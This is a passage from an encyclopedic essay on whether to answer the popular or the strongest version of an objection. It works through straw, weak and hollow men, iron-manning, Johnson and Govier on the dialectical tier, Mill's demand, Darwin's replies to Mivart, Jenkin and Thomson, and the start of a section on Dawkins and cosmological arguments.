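# Answering the popular version of an objection or its strongest version

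## What it means to answer the common form or the strongest form of an objection

An objection is a reason for doubting a claim or the argument behind it. Widely shared objections tend to circulate in several forms: a short one that people repeat in conversation, and longer ones that a few writers have worked out carefully. Anyone who defends a claim in public has to decide which form to answer. That choice affects how much the defence proves and whether it treats opponents fairly. Philosophers who study everyday argument have named several ways of choosing badly, but they agree less about what choosing well would involve.

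Suppose a town council proposes to stop charging fines on overdue library books. Most residents who object say that without fines nobody will return the books. This is the popular version of the objection, the one given by most people who raise it.

A retired librarian then writes a long letter to the local paper. She grants that the books come back in the end but worries about the waiting list. She argues that fines get new and popular titles back on time, and that a slower queue most hurts readers who cannot afford to buy the book. Nobody in town has put the case better, so her letter is the strongest held version of the objection, meaning the best form that a real proponent has stated and defended.

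Finally, a councillor who supports the proposal thinks of a still stronger objection. Without fines, the library would have to enforce its due dates another way, probably by suspending late borrowers' cards, and a suspended card would hurt a poor family more than a small fine does. As far as she knows, no opponent has said this, so it is a reconstructed version, a better form of the objection written by the critic. A "steelman" is the strongest version of an opposing argument that the critic can find or build. The word therefore covers both the librarian's letter and the councillor's idea, although only the letter came from an actual opponent.

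The council could reply to the residents with records from a neighbouring town that dropped its fines and got nearly all its books back. That would answer the reason most objectors gave, but not the librarian's letter, since she never denied that books return. The council could instead reply to the librarian by promising to buy extra copies of any title with a long queue. That might meet her complaint, but a resident who thinks borrowers will keep whatever they take home would expect them to keep the extra copies too. And if the council writes into its proposal that it will never suspend a card for lateness, it fixes a real weakness in its plan without showing whether the town's actual objectors were right.

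Refuting the strongest version of an objection does not by itself refute the weaker ones when the versions rest on different premises, as they do here. Even refuting all three would not show that the fines should be abolished, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The council would still need its own reasons for abolishing them.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

The best-known mistake is the straw man, in which a critic distorts an opponent's argument and refutes the distorted version as if it were the real one. A councillor who told the meeting that the librarian "thinks our readers are thieves" would be doing this. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey give an example from their own profession in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). One speaker suggests that the American Philosophical Association amend its expensive and stressful system of job interviews. The other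 rejects the suggestion on the grounds that completely abandoning the system would hardly be desirable, although the first speaker had only suggested amending it.

Most logic textbooks used to treat the straw man fallacy solely as the distortion of an opponent's argument. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) argued that there is a second kind. As Brian Ribeiro explained in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), a critic can misrepresent the strength of one particular argument, or can misrepresent the strength of the opposition in general by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticise. In this second kind, called the weak man, the critic accurately reports a real but weak argument or opponent, then refutes it as if it stood for the whole opposition.

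Aikin and Casey give the example of a quarrel about local food. A supporter offers several independent reasons for buying local produce: it needs less fertiliser made with petroleum, nobody has to truck it across a continent, and it keeps nearby farms in business. The critic responds only to the point about transport, shows that the fuel saved is very small, and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may well be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered the other reasons.

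A reply can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because the audience draws conclusions from which objection the speaker chose to answer. The resident did say that nobody would return the books, and the neighbouring town's records do show otherwise. But listeners normally assume that a speaker is offering what is relevant and as much as the occasion needs, an assumption the philosopher Paul Grice placed at the centre of his account of conversation in 1975. So a councillor who answers one objection and sits down leads the room to infer that it was the one most worth answering. If she has the librarian's letter in her bag, she knows that inference is false.

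This also makes a weak man harder to detect than a straw man. In *Getting Duped* (2008), published in Scientific American, Robert Talisse and Yvonne Raley point out that a straw man stays close to the opponent's real position, so an attentive listener can sometimes make out the truth behind the exaggeration. A weak man gives no hint of the better arguments it leaves out. Aikin and Casey go further in *Straw man* (2017), arguing that people can detect a misrepresentation of opponents only if they know what the correct representation would be. Someone at the council meeting who has not read the local paper cannot notice that anything is missing.

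Some weak men are easier to spot because the speaker states the inference. Talisse and Raley cite a 2005 editorial in which the conservative writer David Horowitz attacked the views of one professor, Ward Churchill, and then claimed that those views "represent" a substantial segment of the academic community. A reader can at least ask for evidence of that claim. The local-food critic just doesn't mention the other reasons, so the reader has no stated claim to question.

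In 2011, Aikin and Casey added a third form, the hollow man, which is an invented argument attributed to unnamed opponents. The usual sign is the phrase "some say". In one of their examples, a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote a crude first-person speech for "some left-wing men" without naming any of them. Aikin and Casey kept all three forms in their later book, *Straw Man Arguments*.

Whether a remark is a straw man, a weak man or a hollow man depends on facts outside the remark. In November 2005 President George W. Bush said that some people wanted to pull the troops out of Iraq right away, which he called a huge mistake. Talisse and Raley class this as a straw man because his opponents wanted a withdrawal over several months. On the later taxonomy, it looks like a hollow man because Bush did not say who "some people" were. If a few critics did demand immediate withdrawal, the same remark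 is a weak man. Making any of these charges therefore requires finding out who said what, as making the original remark did.

Nutpicking is a relative of the weak man in which the critic picks extreme or foolish people, rather than arguments, to represent the other side, often from online comments. The word dates from August 2006, when the American political blogger Kevin Drum held a contest to name the practice of searching open comment threads for a few cranks to present as proof that liberals are crazy. A reader called BlueMan submitted the winning entry, which Drum announced in Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*. Drum thought the practice refuted itself, because if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence of lunacy a critic can find, the lunacy can't be very widespread. That is a good retort, but it assumes the critic has looked elsewhere and found nothing. A critic who looked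 only in the comments hasn't shown whether the view is common or rare.

Answering the popular version of an objection is not in itself unfair. If most residents do say that nobody will return the books, a councillor who reports and refutes that claim has neither distorted the opposition's view nor singled out its most foolish members. She goes wrong only if she lets her audience take the claim for the opposition's best argument.

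### When it is fair to refute a weak argument

Aikin and Casey do not think that every straw, weak or hollow man is a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating, but the exaggeration may draw the student's attention to her intonation. Logic textbooks fill their exercises with arguments that few sensible people would make, in order to illustrate a form of reasoning without criticizing anyone. Ribeiro had already asked whether philosophy teachers commit the selection form of the fallacy in their ordinary work, since they often simplify opponents' views for convenience or for historical reasons. Aikin and Casey reply that the form alone does not determine whether such a simplification is a fallacy.

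Aikin and Casey illustrate the weak man with an imagined conversation about arguments against gay marriage. Angelina tells Brad about a particularly bad one she has heard, in which a blogger argued that if homosexuals could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. They laugh at it. Aikin and Casey consider this legitimate because Angelina does not infer that the turtle argument is the best the opposition has. They say that dismissing a weak argument can help the rest of a discussion, particularly when the argument has many adherents and takes up time that better arguments need.

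The example doesn't quite fit the justification. One blogger with a turtle is closer to nutpicking than to an argument with many adherents, and it is hard to see how refuting him would help people move on to better arguments. The reasoning works much better for the popular version of an objection, which by definition has many adherents. If half the people at the council meeting believe that the library is about to lose its stock, the meeting will not get to waiting lists until somebody has addressed that belief.

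For Aikin and Casey, any of the three forms becomes a fallacy when the critic's use of it closes off the argument prematurely and wrongly impugns the other side's competence. The local-food critic does both when, after dealing with the fuel, he treats the whole case as finished and its supporters as silly. Angelina does neither, largely because of how she and Brad introduce the turtle. He has said that there are many arguments and she has called this one particularly bad, so nobody could mistake it for a fair sample. A councillor can protect herself in the same way by saying that she is starting with the most common worry and will address a more serious one later, provided she then does so.

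### The iron man

Degrading an opponent's argument can be a fault, and Aikin and Casey hold that improving it is also a fallacy in some circumstances. They use the name iron man for the practice of making an opponent's argument stronger than it is. One person offers an argument or position that is not defensible, and a second person reconstructs it in a more defensible form, often for an audience that may care about the issue, the first speaker, or both.

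They see several reasons to answer the strongest version of an objection. People who argue in order to reach the truth do best against the most robust opponent available, and if they cannot find one, they may have to construct one. Interpreting people charitably also shows them respect, especially members of groups that are seldom heard. Teachers could hardly work without this kind of charity. When a student says that the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment is impossible because nobody could choose without knowing anything about themselves, a professor may answer as though the student had noticed that social relations make people who they are. The student almost certainly didn't mean that much, but the answer shows him how to develop his objection. But a second student, who responds to a lecture on Descartes with a rambling story about cough syrup and chickens, gets a brief reply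 at most, because class time is limited.

The case they find plainly objectionable comes from politics. On 1 January 2012, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast Lesley Stahl's interview with Eric Cantor, then a leader of the Republican majority in the House of Representatives. Stahl asked him to reconcile his party's position that taxes must never rise, supposedly inspired by Ronald Reagan, with the fact that Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised them, and his spokesperson interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, though she was correct.

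The blogger Jim Hoft then defended Cantor. He wrote that the top rate of individual income tax was 70 percent when Reagan took office and 28 percent by 1986, and that critics were playing with numbers to pretend that the increases had equalled the cuts. This position is far more defensible than Cantor's because it concerns the net effect over several years. But Stahl had asked whether Reagan ever raised taxes, and Hoft's figures do not bear on that question. A reader who met the exchange through Hoft would nevertheless think that Stahl had overlooked the net effect and that Cantor had corrected her. As Aikin and Casey put it, Hoft made a straw man of Stahl by improving Cantor's argument.

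From cases like these they draw four rough conditions. Iron-manning is fallacious

1. when it is clear that the argument up for reconstruction is unlikely to be relevant or successful;
2. when it is clear that improving the argument and responding to it will take more time than there is, and other issues are clearly more salient;
3. when, even if there is time and there may be something relevant in the argument, responding to this speaker in these circumstances clearly encourages further badly formed arguments;
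4. when the improved argument makes it look as though earlier critics had been attacking a straw man.

Aikin and Casey describe the first pair as questions of economy, about how to spend limited time and attention, and the other pair as questions about keeping the exchange in good order. They do not dwell on another difference between their conditions, which is whether labelling the weaker version as weaker would solve the problem. It would have in Stahl's case. If Hoft had written that Cantor's denial was false and that a better defence of Republican policy would point to the net effect, he could have made all his points about tax rates without wronging her. But a professor who labelled the cough syrup objection as weak would still lose the time spent answering it.

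The repeated word "clear" is awkward because the person who judges that an argument is hopeless, or that its author will only be encouraged, is usually the person who would rather not answer it. A council that found the librarian tiresome could easily persuade itself of either. Aikin and Casey offer the conditions only as rough criteria, which seem to fit best in classrooms and comment threads, where someone has the recognised job of keeping order. Their evidence that indulging bad arguers does harm is also somewhat indirect. They cite research suggesting that readers who see rude or irrelevant comments under an article later recall the article less accurately. This finding concerns the effect of the comments and does not show that a charitable reply to them makes things worse.

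In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), the journal version of the argument, Aikin and Casey draw a lesson about open-mindedness. They think the bad cases help to show the limits of that virtue. Other criticism of steelmanning has come from people who once recommended it and then changed their minds.

### How many objections, and which

Ralph Johnson, a logician at the University of Windsor in Ontario, concluded that an argument is complete only if the arguer addresses objections to it. Logicians had traditionally defined an argument by its premises and conclusion. Johnson added a second layer, the "dialectical tier", in which the arguer states objections and rival positions and responds to them.

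Johnson thinks the purpose of arguing is to persuade someone by giving reasons. That person does not agree yet, and if she has an objection in mind, she will not be persuaded until the arguer has dealt with it. *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus* (Johnson, 2007) adds that arguers want their reasoning both to be rational and to look rational, and that silence about a known objection looks like a lapse to their audience.

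Johnson quotes the biologist Francis Collins on reading C. S. Lewis's defence of Christianity. Lewis seemed to know all of Collins's objections and answered each one within a page or two. Johnson uses the story to show that anticipating objections persuades people, but it also bears on which version of an objection to answer, because Collins describes his objections to faith as "those of a schoolboy". By his account, he was moved by answers to the objections he actually had, even though he later judged those objections to be poor. A response to the most sophisticated case against belief might not have affected him. This is one man's memory of changing his mind, so it shows only that this can happen.

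Trudy Govier, a Canadian philosopher who shares much of Johnson's approach, welcomed the proposal but asked where it would stop. *Arguing Forever?* (Govier 1997) points out that new objections can appear at any time. Suppose an arguer finishes answering every objection to her position on 30 November, after years of labour. If a reader thinks of a new one on 1 December, her argument is incomplete again. There is also a regress. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so by Johnson's rule it too needs replies to the objections against it, and so do those replies. In a later book, Govier called the result "a staircase that mounts forever".

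Johnson (2002), in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, gave three answers. First, he said he had meant the requirement to apply to paradigm cases of argument, and admitted that his text had been confusing about this. Second, he argued that whatever stops people from demanding a further argument for every premise will also stop them from demanding a further reply to every reply. Third, he said the regress ends once somebody specifies which objections an arguer is obliged to answer. The first two answers make the regress less of a problem, but only the third would help the council decide what to do on the night of the meeting, and that specification was still to be worked out.

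Govier distinguishes an Exhaustive Case, which answers every objection raised up to a given date, from a Good Case, which answers every significant one. An objection can be significant because it is logically serious, meaning that if it held, it would refute the position or show the argument to be worthless, or because the audience takes it seriously. Govier therefore holds that an arguer should respond to an objection the audience seems to find important, even if the arguer finds it "entirely silly and frivolous".

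In a note, Govier gives two reasons against selecting objections by logical merit alone. The first is that the purpose of arguing, as she and Johnson understand it, is to persuade an audience, so arguers have to address the objections their audience actually has. The second is that if arguers had to answer only the objections with real logical force, they would have to decide for themselves which ones those were, and would be liable to judge in their own favour. They can check more objectively what other people say and believe. The second reason seems to me a better defence of attending to the popular version, because it applies even to an arguer who cares only about being right.

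In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), Govier offered a simpler rule for students and personal use, which Johnson quotes in his 2007 paper. A person who argues for a claim should check that the argument is cogent, then "discover or construct" one alternative position, one objection to the claim, and one objection to the argument. The arguer should think these through fairly and respond as carefully as possible.

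This is hard to fault as a habit for people who would otherwise consider nothing, but it doesn't settle which version of an objection to address. The councillor could satisfy it with the vanishing books, the waiting list or the suspended cards, and the word "construct" even allows an objection that nobody has made. Johnson makes similar complaints. He suspects that an objection to a conclusion and an alternative to it will often be the same, and he finds the number one arbitrary. His main complaint is that it makes no allowance for some objections being stronger or better known than others.

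He instead proposes three factors, each of which increases the arguer's obligation to answer an objection. He explains them with a military metaphor, which he concedes is unfashionable, comparing the objection to a volley fired at a position. Strength is the volley's capacity to destroy the position. Proximity is how close to the position it is fired from, since a shot from very far away is unlikely to hit. Salience is how prominent the objection is in the surrounding debate.

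In the library case, the most salient objection is not the strongest. Everyone is saying that nobody will return the books, so that claim has salience but not much else. The librarian's letter has strength, and perhaps proximity too, since she shares the council's concern for poorer readers. Because salience generally favours answering the popular version and strength favours answering the best one, an arguer with room for a single reply would need to know which factor comes first.

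Johnson's 2007 paper does not rank strength, proximity and salience, and it describes salience in two ways. Johnson first says that salience "combines both strength and proximity", which would make it more a product of the other two than a rival to them. But he also explains it as how large the objection looms, and an objection can loom very large without having any merit. The second sense is more useful because it names something that strength does not. The metaphor of an objection as a volley implies that an arguer may safely ignore a weak one even if it hits. Yet Johnson also holds, against Govier's rule, that an arguer must deal with any well-known objection, so the paper gives conflicting guidance on objections that are well known but weak.

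Johnson comes closest to saying which objections take priority when he lists what a successful treatment of objections requires. The arguer must state each objection accurately, respond to it adequately, and deal with the appropriate ones. She fails the last requirement if she leaves out a salient objection, one that is "well-known and important", however well she handles the rest. Because of the "and", though, it is unclear whether being well known is enough. Johnson admits near the end that the notions of proximity, strength and salience are "more metaphor than developed doctrine".

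### Mill's demand

The classic case for answering the strongest version long predates this literature and appears in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argues that people who have never grappled with the case against their opinions do not properly understand those opinions, even when they are true. He writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." In his view, someone who cannot refute the reasons on the other side, and does not even know what they are, has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgment.

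Mill says it is not enough to hear the other side's reasons from one's own teachers, who present them in their own words along with refutations. A person must hear them from people who actually believe them and defend them in earnest, and must know them "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Only where an important truth has no living opponents does Mill tell its defenders to imagine some and supply them with the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. So he treats reconstruction as a substitute for hearing the strongest version from someone who holds it, not as the normal way of being fair.

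Mill makes an exception for mathematics because, he says, all the argument there is on one side and there are no objections to answer. In natural science, he thinks another explanation of the same facts is always possible, so people don't understand the grounds for believing in oxygen until they know why the theory of phlogiston (a substance chemists once thought burning bodies gave off) cannot be true. A student can learn the best case for phlogiston and exactly why it failed in the same lesson. Mill is not asking anyone to present the two theories as comparably supported, which would be false balance.

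Mill thought that ninety-nine in a hundred educated men were ignorant in this way, even those who could argue fluently for their opinions, but he had no data. Govier reports a study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of school failure, unemployment, and former prisoners' return to crime. Between thirty and forty percent could not state a position different from their own, and half could not state an objection to their own view. These figures are lower than Mill's, but Kuhn's test was far easier because she asked for any objection, while Mill wanted the best one.

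Readers who cite Mill in support of answering the strongest version sometimes overlook two points in the same chapter. First, he also expects people to be able to defend their beliefs against "at least the common objections", so he never treats mastery of the best case as a reason to neglect the ordinary one. Second, his demand concerns what a person must know before he is entitled to an opinion, which does not imply that he must publish a reply to all of it. Govier and Johnson, by contrast, write about what an arguer owes an audience. The councillor could meet Mill's demand by spending an afternoon with the librarian, and Govier's by explaining to the meeting that the books will come back.

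Mill's own practice was looser than his rule. Johnson uses *On Liberty* as a model of how to anticipate objections, and examines Mill's reply to an objection to the claim that all silencing of discussion assumes infallibility. The objection is that a government assumes no more infallibility when it forbids error than when it does anything else on its own judgment. Mill says this objection is "likely to be made" and would "probably take some such form as the following". He names nobody who had made it, and Johnson reads him as answering what he could imagine someone saying.

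## Darwin's replies to objections in The Origin of Species

John Stuart Mill wanted people to know the best case against their own opinions, and Charles Darwin came close to printing that case against his theory in the sixth edition of *The Origin of Species* (Darwin, 1872). Darwin argued that species descend, with changes, from earlier species, and that natural selection is the main cause of those changes. Individuals differ slightly, those whose differences help them survive leave more offspring, and the offspring tend to inherit the differences. Critics had been attacking both claims for thirteen years, and Darwin devoted two chapters mainly to answering them.

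### How Darwin chose what to answer

In the earlier of these chapters, Darwin supposes that "a crowd of difficulties" has already occurred to the reader. He admits that he can hardly think about some of them without being "in some degree staggered". He sorts them under four heads:

- why we don't see innumerable transitional forms everywhere;
- how selection could produce an organ like the eye, or an animal with the habits of a bat;
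- how bees and other animals could acquire their instincts;
- why crosses between species are sterile when crosses between varieties are fertile.

All four were in the first edition of 1859, so Darwin had put them to himself before any reviewer could.

In the next chapter, Darwin discusses other people's objections. He says it would be useless to discuss all of them, because many came from writers who "have not taken the trouble to understand the subject". An author can make that complaint too easily, since he decides who has understood him. Even Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, conceded in his own essay *The Origin of Species* that the book was "by no means an easy book to read".

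Darwin excuses himself from answering such critics but then answers several of them. One had reasoned that if long life is an advantage, natural selection must make all descendants live longer than their ancestors. Darwin replies that a plant can die every winter and still survive as seed. Another had argued that because the animals of Egypt had not changed in three or four thousand years, probably no animals anywhere had. Darwin remarks that animals unchanged since the start of the glacial period would have made "an incomparably stronger case", because they had lived through great changes of climate. He answers this stronger case by saying that selection preserves useful variations when they happen to arise, but nothing guarantees that they will. His reconstruction of the objection is fair because the reader can see what the critic said and what Darwin added.

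Darwin treats other objections with more respect. The palaeontologist Heinrich Bronn and the botanist Carl Nägeli had argued that selection could not have produced features that seem useless to the organism, such as the arrangement of leaves on a stem. Darwin finds "much force" in this and concedes that his earlier editions probably underrated variation that arises without selection.

Darwin's longest reply is to the zoologist St George Mivart, who had collected every objection he could find, including those Darwin had raised himself. Darwin singles out "the one new point which appears to have struck many readers" and, for lack of space, discusses only the most illustrative of Mivart's examples. So he was considering how much an objection had impressed readers, which Ralph Johnson later called salience, as well as how strong it was.

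### Mivart and the first stages of a useful organ

Mivart accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection could explain it. Selection can preserve an organ only if the organ is already useful. Many organs seem useful only when well developed, so it is hard to see how selection could have produced their early stages.

One of Mivart's examples was baleen, the fringed plates with which some whales strain food from the water. He granted that selection would enlarge baleen once it was big enough to work, but asked how it began. Darwin answered by comparing the beaks of ducks and geese. A shoveller duck has 188 thin plates along each side of its upper beak and feeds by sifting water through them. A common duck has about fifty coarser plates a side and still sifts. A common goose has about twenty-seven blunt knobs a side and uses them only to tear grass. The Egyptian goose, whose beak is closer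 to the common duck's, eats mostly grass but also squirts water out at the corners of its bill. A row of knobs for gripping could therefore become a sieve by small steps, each of them useful. Darwin also calculated that if a shoveller's head were as long as that of a fairly large member of a small whale species, its plates would be six inches long, two-thirds the length of that whale's baleen.

Darwin argues only that it "is not incredible" that the ancestors of whales had mouths like ducks. This is enough to answer Mivart's claim that natural selection was "demonstrably insufficient", because that claim fails if even one route is possible, but it is not evidence that whales took that route.

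Another critic, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, had foreseen this kind of reply in *The Origin of Species* (1867), an anonymous review of Darwin's book. Jenkin considered the objection about half-formed organs and dropped it. He wrote that a believer who is free to invent ancestors, enemies and climates "must be a dull fellow" if he cannot explain the difficulty away. Jenkin preferred arguments that could not be answered by inventing such details.

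Darwin's reply about flat-fish was less successful. A young sole has an eye on each side of its head, and one later moves round to join the other. Mivart thought that moving an eye a small fraction of the way would not help the fish and would probably harm it. Darwin cited the naturalist Malm, who had watched young flat-fish tire, fall on one side and strain the lower eye upward, once through about seventy degrees, while their skulls were still soft. Darwin supposed that offspring would inherit the effects of this straining. Later biologists rejected that mechanism but found evidence of a gradual change. In 2008 the palaeontologist Matt Friedman described fossil flat-fish, about fifty million years old, whose adults had one eye partway round the head. So fish with the partial shift that Mivart thought probably harmful had lived to adulthood.

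These replies did not end the argument. By 1872 Darwin could say that almost all naturalists accepted evolution in some form, but many biologists doubted until well into the twentieth century that natural selection was its main cause. No single discovery settled Mivart's objection, so biologists have had to answer it one organ at a time, using better fossils and a better theory of inheritance.

### Jenkin and the diluted advantage

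Jenkin chose his objections deliberately, as Darwin did his replies. Earlier opponents had mostly disputed the facts about animals, and Jenkin thought the Darwinians had won that argument. Others had called the theory dangerous to religion or tried to ridicule it. Jenkin proposed instead to "admit the facts, and examine the reasoning".

Jenkin's best-known argument concerns what breeders called a sport, a rare individual with some marked peculiarity. He imagines a million animals born, of which ten thousand survive to breed. One of the million has twice the usual chance of surviving. That is still one chance in fifty, so it will probably die without offspring.

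Suppose that it does survive. It will almost certainly mate with an ordinary animal, and Jenkin assumes that the young will fall midway between their parents. Historians call this assumption blending inheritance. The young then have only half their parent's extra chance of surviving, and when they mate with ordinary animals their own young have half of that. Jenkin gives these rough figures:

| Generation | Chance of surviving (average animal = 1) | Number born | Expected survivors |
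|---|---|---|---|
| The sport | 2 | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| Its young | 1½ | 100 | About 1½ |
| Their young | 1¼ | 150 | Nearly 2 |
| The next generation | 1⅛ | 200 | Rather more than 2 |

After *n* generations the advantage is 1 + (½)ⁿ. By the tenth generation the extra chance is less than one part in a thousand, and the few surviving descendants have nothing to distinguish them. Jenkin describes the sport as "swamped by numbers". His count of the young is too low, since by his own totals each pair would need about two hundred to keep the population steady. Correcting it gives the sport more descendants, but each inherits just as little of the advantage. He also illustrates the argument with a racist story about a white castaway, which the arithmetic does not depend on.

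Morris (1994) recounts that Darwin read Jenkin's review in June 1867 and did not learn who had written it for about a year and a half. By then he had decided that it was the most valuable criticism of *The Origin of Species* he had ever read. Pikaia's *Darwin e Jenkin una storia ancora in corso* (2026) quotes his remark that Jenkin had given him much trouble but had been more useful to him than any other essay or review.

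In the sixth edition's chapter on natural selection, Darwin admits that before reading the review he had not appreciated how rarely single variations, slight or strong, could last. He thinks the point is indisputable. He therefore bases the theory on small differences that many individuals share. If a curved beak helped a bird to feed, one bird with a strongly curved beak would have a very poor chance of changing its species. But if many birds with more or less curved beaks survived in each generation, and even more of the straightest-beaked birds died, the species would change.

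Jenkin had already conceded that selection could lengthen the legs of hares, because in every generation an enormous number of hares have longer legs than their parents. But he denied that it could produce a new organ, and he thought that variation in any one direction soon reached a limit, as breeders of racehorses had found. Darwin's revision met the argument about sports but left these two disputes open.

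The revision also gave Darwin a reply to Mivart, who believed that new species appeared suddenly. Darwin answers that accidents and crossing with ordinary animals would usually wipe out an abrupt variation, so several greatly changed individuals would have to appear at once in the same district for Mivart to be right. Darwin is reusing Jenkin's objection here, which is good evidence that he had learned from it.

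But Darwin still had no adequate theory of inheritance. If offspring always fall midway between their parents, the differences within a population shrink quickly, and selection soon has little to act on unless new ones arise. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas provided the answer. He published them in 1866, but few biologists noticed them until 1900. Parents pass on separate units, now called genes, which do not blend. A gene's visible effect can disappear in one generation and return at full strength in the next.

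Jenkin had considered something like this. He wrote that if all the sport's descendants kept its full advantage, it would follow "from mere mathematics" that they would probably replace the old form. He rejected the idea as contrary to ordinary experience and hardly Darwin's theory at all. So his objection failed, but he had correctly identified the assumption it depended on. His point about chance held up. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new gene giving a one percent advantage still disappears about 98 times in 100.

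### Thomson and the age of the Earth

Jenkin also presented an argument from the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and explained it with the example of a hot iron ball hanging in the air. If the ball is hotter inside than outside, it must be cooling, and someone who knows how iron conducts heat can work out how long ago it would have been too hot to stay solid. The Earth is also hotter inside than outside, so a physicist can estimate when it was molten. The Sun has a limited store of energy and is losing it at a rate physicists can measure.

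Jenkin reported an estimated age of five hundred million years for the Sun and one of the same order for the Earth. He described a lecture audience laughing when told that the world would stay habitable for only a hundred million years more. Jenkin thought these figures far too small for Darwin's theory, enormous as they sounded. Wild animals had shown no great visible change in a thousand years, and he doubted that a thousand times as much change would turn a dog into a cat. He concluded that a few hundred million years could not produce all living things from one or two ancestors.

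Thomson mainly disagreed with geologists who assumed that slow processes had always acted at much the same rate. *Geological Time* (1869), by the physicist P. G. Tait, reviews a paper by Thomson titled *The Uniformitarian Theory of Geology briefly refuted*. But Darwin depended on those geologists. In 1859 he wrote that any reader who did not admit "how incomprehensibly vast" past time had been might close the book. Thomson quoted that sentence in *Of Geological Dynamics* as evidence against Huxley. Darwin had also estimated that the sea took three hundred million years to wear away the Weald, a district of southern England. Jenkin mocked this figure in 1867, although Darwin had removed it from the book in 1861. Darwin had also removed the word "incomprehensibly" by the sixth edition.

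Darwin replies briefly in the book's last chapter. He calls Thomson's objection probably "one of the gravest as yet advanced". He says only that nobody knows how many years a species takes to change, and that many thinkers doubt whether anyone knows enough about the Earth's interior to calculate its age. Elsewhere he suggests that conditions, and therefore species, may have changed faster when the Earth was young. Darwin did not claim that these replies refuted Thomson, and they did not. A reader in 1872 could learn from the *Origin* itself that the theory seemed to need more time than the leading physicist of the day allowed.

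Thomson's view prevailed for the rest of the century, and in 1897 he cut his estimate of the Earth's age to between twenty and forty million years. But his former assistant John Perry had shown in 1895 that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its deep interior than through the crust. The discovery of radioactivity in 1896 led to a way of dating rocks directly, and by the 1950s geologists had put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years. Darwin was right to doubt Thomson's calculation, though he could not have identified the error in it.

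### "Why are there still apes?"

Even after following all of this, a reader could ask why there are still apes if humans came from apes, a question creationists have made famous. Darwin discusses two similar questions. Some writers had asked why apes had not acquired human intelligence, and he declines to offer causes because they would all be guesses. Bronn had asked how a variety could live alongside its parent species.

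Bronn's question is the more serious one, because Darwin himself says that in a fully stocked country each new form tends to exterminate "its own less improved parent-form", so a reader may fairly wonder why any parent form is left. Darwin replies that the two might live together if they had become fitted for slightly different habits or conditions. The strongest version of the apes objection that anyone has actually held was therefore in print by 1872, with an answer. Most people who ask about apes probably have a simpler version in mind, in which today's apes turn into people and none should be left.

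Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CC150* gives the usual short answer to the question of why apes still exist. Humans and other apes share an ancestor whose population split into separate lines. The question is like asking why there are still Europeans if many Americans and Australians descend from them.

Short answers to the question of why monkeys and apes still exist can be incomplete or misleading. Why Evolution Is True's *12 Days of Evolution. #10* (2015) criticises a popular video for saying that apes still exist because they "are good at being apes". The video left out the important point that the common ancestor was not the same as any living ape. Neyman, in *If humans descended from monkeys, why are there still monkeys?*, writes for a Christian site and also rejects the objection, partly because a parent species can survive alongside a new one. But he says that evolutionists do not claim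 humans descended from monkeys. That needs qualifying because, as Sapiens explains, humans did evolve from ancient apes and, further back, from ancient monkeys, though not from any species alive today.

Some creationists advise against asking why there are still monkeys. In LightSource's *Why Are There Still Monkeys?*, a creationist writer introduces the question by warning that there are common arguments "which creationists should not use", and adds that saying so concedes nothing to evolution. According to Talk.Origins Archive, the creationist group Answers in Genesis has listed the question among the arguments creationists should not use. A biologist who answers it and then declares creationism refuted has therefore used a weak man, and creationists can cite their own published advice to show this.

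People still ask why monkeys exist if humans evolved from them. Herschel Walker raised this objection at a church event in 2022, while running for the United States Senate in Georgia. National Geographic's *Monkeys and Uncles* explains that answering it is tiresome because the responder has to correct the premise and also explain why we should expect monkeys to exist. The article adds that some people who accept evolution share the misconception. Scientific American's *15 Answers to Creationist Nonsense* warns that flimsy objections can put even well-informed people at a disadvantage because there are so many of them. Some creationists have dropped the monkey objection, but a teacher still has to answer a student who raises it.

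A 2024 Gallup poll found that 37 percent of American adults believed that God had created humans in their present form within roughly the last ten thousand years, down from 44 percent when Gallup first asked in 1982. Gallup did not ask for reasons, so the poll cannot show how many of these people are puzzled by apes and how many are relying on scripture. It also cannot show what would have happened if Darwin had devoted a chapter to apes. His replies to Mivart, Jenkin and Thomson concerned the power of natural selection and the time available to it. Someone could accept all of them and still believe that evolution meant today's apes turning into people.

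## The God Delusion and the charge of ignoring serious theology

Darwin replied at length to specialists and left the question about apes for others to answer. Critics accuse Richard Dawkins, an Oxford biologist and one of the best-known atheists alive, of doing the opposite in *The God Delusion* (2006), answering what ordinary believers think about God without learning what philosophers and theologians have argued. The book concludes that there is almost certainly no God, and it has sold more than four million copies.

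One common objection to atheism is that the world must have come from somewhere. Cosmological arguments develop this thought. They start from the fact that the world exists, or that things in it change, and conclude that something outside the world must be responsible.

### "What caused God?"

The popular version of the first-cause argument is short:

1. Everything has a cause.
2. So the universe has a cause.
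3. That cause is God.

The standard reply is to ask what caused God, and it is a good reply to this version. If everything has a cause, God has one too and is not the first cause. If God has no cause, the opening premise is false, and the believer has given no other reason to think the universe needs a cause.

The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser thinks this exchange is a waste of time. In his July 2011 blog post *So You Think You Understand the Cosmological Argument?*, he lists twelve defenders of cosmological arguments, from Plato to Richard Swinburne, and claims that none of them argued from the premise that everything has a cause. A single counterexample from their writings could refute this claim, but he is right about Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose arguments Dawkins discusses first. In a later post, Feser (2014) quotes Aquinas denying that a thing must have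 a cause merely because it exists.

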